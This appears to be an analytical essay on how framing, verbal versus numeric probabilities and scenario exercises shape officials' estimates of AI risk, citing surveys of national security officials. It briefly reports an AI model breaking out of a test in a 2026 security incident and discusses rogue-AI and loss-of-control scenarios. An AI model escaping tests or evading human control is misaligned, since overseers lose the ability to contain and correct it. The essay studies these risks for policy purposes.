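Someone who relies on the gist sees a choice between saving some people and perhaps saving nobody, and takes the certain option. When the problem is worded in terms of deaths, the choice is between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, so the gamble looks better. In other experiments, framing effects grow when researchers remove the numbers from the problems, which fits this account.

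The comparison between agents and students can't establish that experience caused the difference, because people who choose intelligence work may have differed from other students to begin with. Agents may also read more into wording because their work has taught them to ask why a source chose particular words. That habit would be useful with a real informant but not in a randomized experiment.

If the theory is right, senior officials could be more sensitive than AI researchers to a briefing that gives only the gist, such as "AI could end humanity" or "AI will probably be fine". Including the numbers might help if the officials use them.

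### Opposite versions of the same question

The best evidence on how wording affects officials' probability estimates comes from Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners while they attended advanced military education programs. They estimated the chances that statements about international affairs were true.

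For 280 questions, he randomly gave officials one of two opposite versions. On one question, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less to allow for a tie. Across all the questions they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the 280.

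Officials therefore tended to favor whichever possibility the question mentioned. Friedman suggests this is because people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or because they tend to agree with what they read. Leaning toward 50% when unsure can't explain the pattern, because it would pull both answers toward 50% and leave their total at 100%.

Suppose officials' evidence supports a 30% chance that AI will escape human control within some period. With a bias of this size, they might answer 35% when asked whether it will escape and 75% when asked whether it will stay under control. The second answer implies only a 25% chance of escape, so the choice of question would shift their estimate by 10 percentage points. Most of the survey's questions were about present facts, but the officials' tendency to believe false statements was even stronger in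 their forecasts.

The officials were also badly overconfident. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. At the start of some surveys, a randomly chosen group spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their answers were more accurate than the control group's and less extreme, averaging 23 points from 50% compared with 28.

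This is a rare demonstration that a short briefing can change officials' probability estimates. But the briefing told them how to use the scale and gave them no new facts about the events. Some officials may just have followed the advice. Their greater accuracy doesn't rule that out, since an overconfident person who moves every answer toward 50% because they were told to will usually become more accurate.

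The same advice could mislead people about rare disasters. If an official moved her estimate toward 50% by the same proportion as the trained group, a 5% estimate for human extinction would rise to about 13%, without any evidence that extinction was more likely. Training for AI forecasts should therefore cover small probabilities separately.

### A hostage rescue in words and numbers

Intelligence reports often use phrases such as "very likely" because officials worry that percentages would make guesses seem scientific and encourage rash action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this concern on 407 national security officials at two military colleges. The officials read scenarios that gave the odds in either words or percentages. They rated their support for a proposed action, and for waiting to gather more information,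 on seven-point scales.

In one scenario, ISIS is holding three American aid workers. Analysts say either that the hostages are "likely" to be at a certain compound or that there is a 65% chance they are. If they are there, special forces are either "very likely" to rescue them alive or have an 80% chance of doing so. If the raid fails, ISIS will almost certainly kill the hostages.

Percentages made officials more cautious about this raid. Among the 199 officials at the second college, average support fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. At the first college, support for the same version of the raid fell by 0.92 points. But officials there also judged more optimistic and pessimistic versions, a drone strike, and a plan to aid local forces. Across all of these, support fell by an average of only 0.10 points, which could be chance.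 The evidence is therefore mixed on whether numbers make officials more cautious in general, but it clearly counts against the fear that numbers make them reckless.

The officials may have had a good reason to hesitate over the raid. Percentages make it easy to calculate the chance of success:

65% × 80% = 52%

"Likely" and "very likely" sound more encouraging than that. An older review found that people typically take the two phrases to mean about 69% and 85%, which together would put the chance of success at about 59%. The words and numbers may therefore have given the officials somewhat different information. If so, their different decisions were partly justified and not purely a framing effect.

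In a second experiment, officials at the first college made their own estimates, using either percentages or seven verbal categories. Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers, averaging 26 points from 50% compared with 19 for the verbal group, and their accuracy scores were about 14% worse. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the difference in accuracy, and the format made no significant difference among those who did better than the median. Using numbers thus seems to have made officials more certain of their own estimates, even though it made them more careful with other people's.

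Expressing probabilities in words is a particular problem for AI risk because the lowest of the seven categories, "remote", covered everything from 0 to 14%. The median extinction estimates of the XPT's superforecasters (0.38%) and experts (3%) would both be "remote", so a minister who read only the words would not know that the two groups disagreed.

### What officials think about AI

Research on policymakers' views of AI is recent and scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, found only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions of AI. That study surveyed 690 local officials about uses of AI such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

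Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. The practitioners' median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

The survey also shows why the definition of a risk matters. Among respondents, 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more, but only about a quarter put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 that high. Many apparently think people could lose control of some AI systems without a global catastrophe. A headline about the 33% could easily mislead readers.

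These figures may not represent officials in general, since more than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey. Respondents also took the survey only once, so the results can't show what had shaped their views.

Repeating the survey would be informative because it closed on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had been involved in a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. If the same people now gave higher estimates, much of the increase could be justified, because an AI system that breaks out of a test is much stronger evidence about whether people can control AI than a story about an imaginary breakout.

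### The untested step from story to belief

Many officials have spent hours in simulated AI crises. Rich Girven of the research organization RAND reports 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios, with policymakers among the players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack and players acting as the president's top security advisers recommend a response. In another scenario, an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. A second report titled *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises on the pandemic scenario with 119 participants, including senior officials.

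In Canada, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, spent a day in March 2025 discussing futures that ranged from a stall in AI progress to a rogue superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in *AI National Security Scenarios* that participants in such an exercise consider the question "What if they occurred?" and deliberately set aside which future is most likely.

That is a sensible way to prepare for emergencies, but participants may not keep the two questions apart. Like Tetlock's political experts, an official who spends two hours in an exercise fighting rogue AI agents might leave thinking they are more likely than she did before, even if the exercise contained no evidence for it. She might also learn something real, such as that her government has no plan for shutting the agents down.

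No published study seems to have measured policymakers' estimates of AI risk before and after a briefing, a scenario exercise or an argument. The closest is Kestin and Soares's survey of the audience at a public lecture at Harvard. Schiff and Schiff's experiment tested whether stories attract attention, and the hostage experiment tested how stated probabilities affect decisions, though not decisions about AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether paying attention to a story about AI changes a probability estimate, or whether such a change would then affect officials' decisions on AI.

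A bigger change in belief needn't have a bigger effect on decisions. Suppose a law would cost $1 billion and reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. Judged only by expected cost, it is worth passing if

P(catastrophe) × 0.1 × $1,000 billion > $1 billion

which means that the chance of catastrophe must be above 1%. A story that moves a legislator from 2% to 20% shouldn't change her vote, because she should already support the law. One that moves her colleague from 0.5% to 2% should change his. And a story that convinces either of them that the law wouldn't work could cost it a vote without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

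RAND's exercises would be a good place to study the whole sequence. Each lasts two hours, and together they have taken up more than 1,400 player hours, or about 700 player slots. Organizers could ask players for the probability of a rogue AI attack and which policies they would support before the exercise, immediately afterward and a month later. Half the players could start with a crisis unrelated to AI, to show how much of any change came from the AI story rather than from spending two hours in a simulated crisis.
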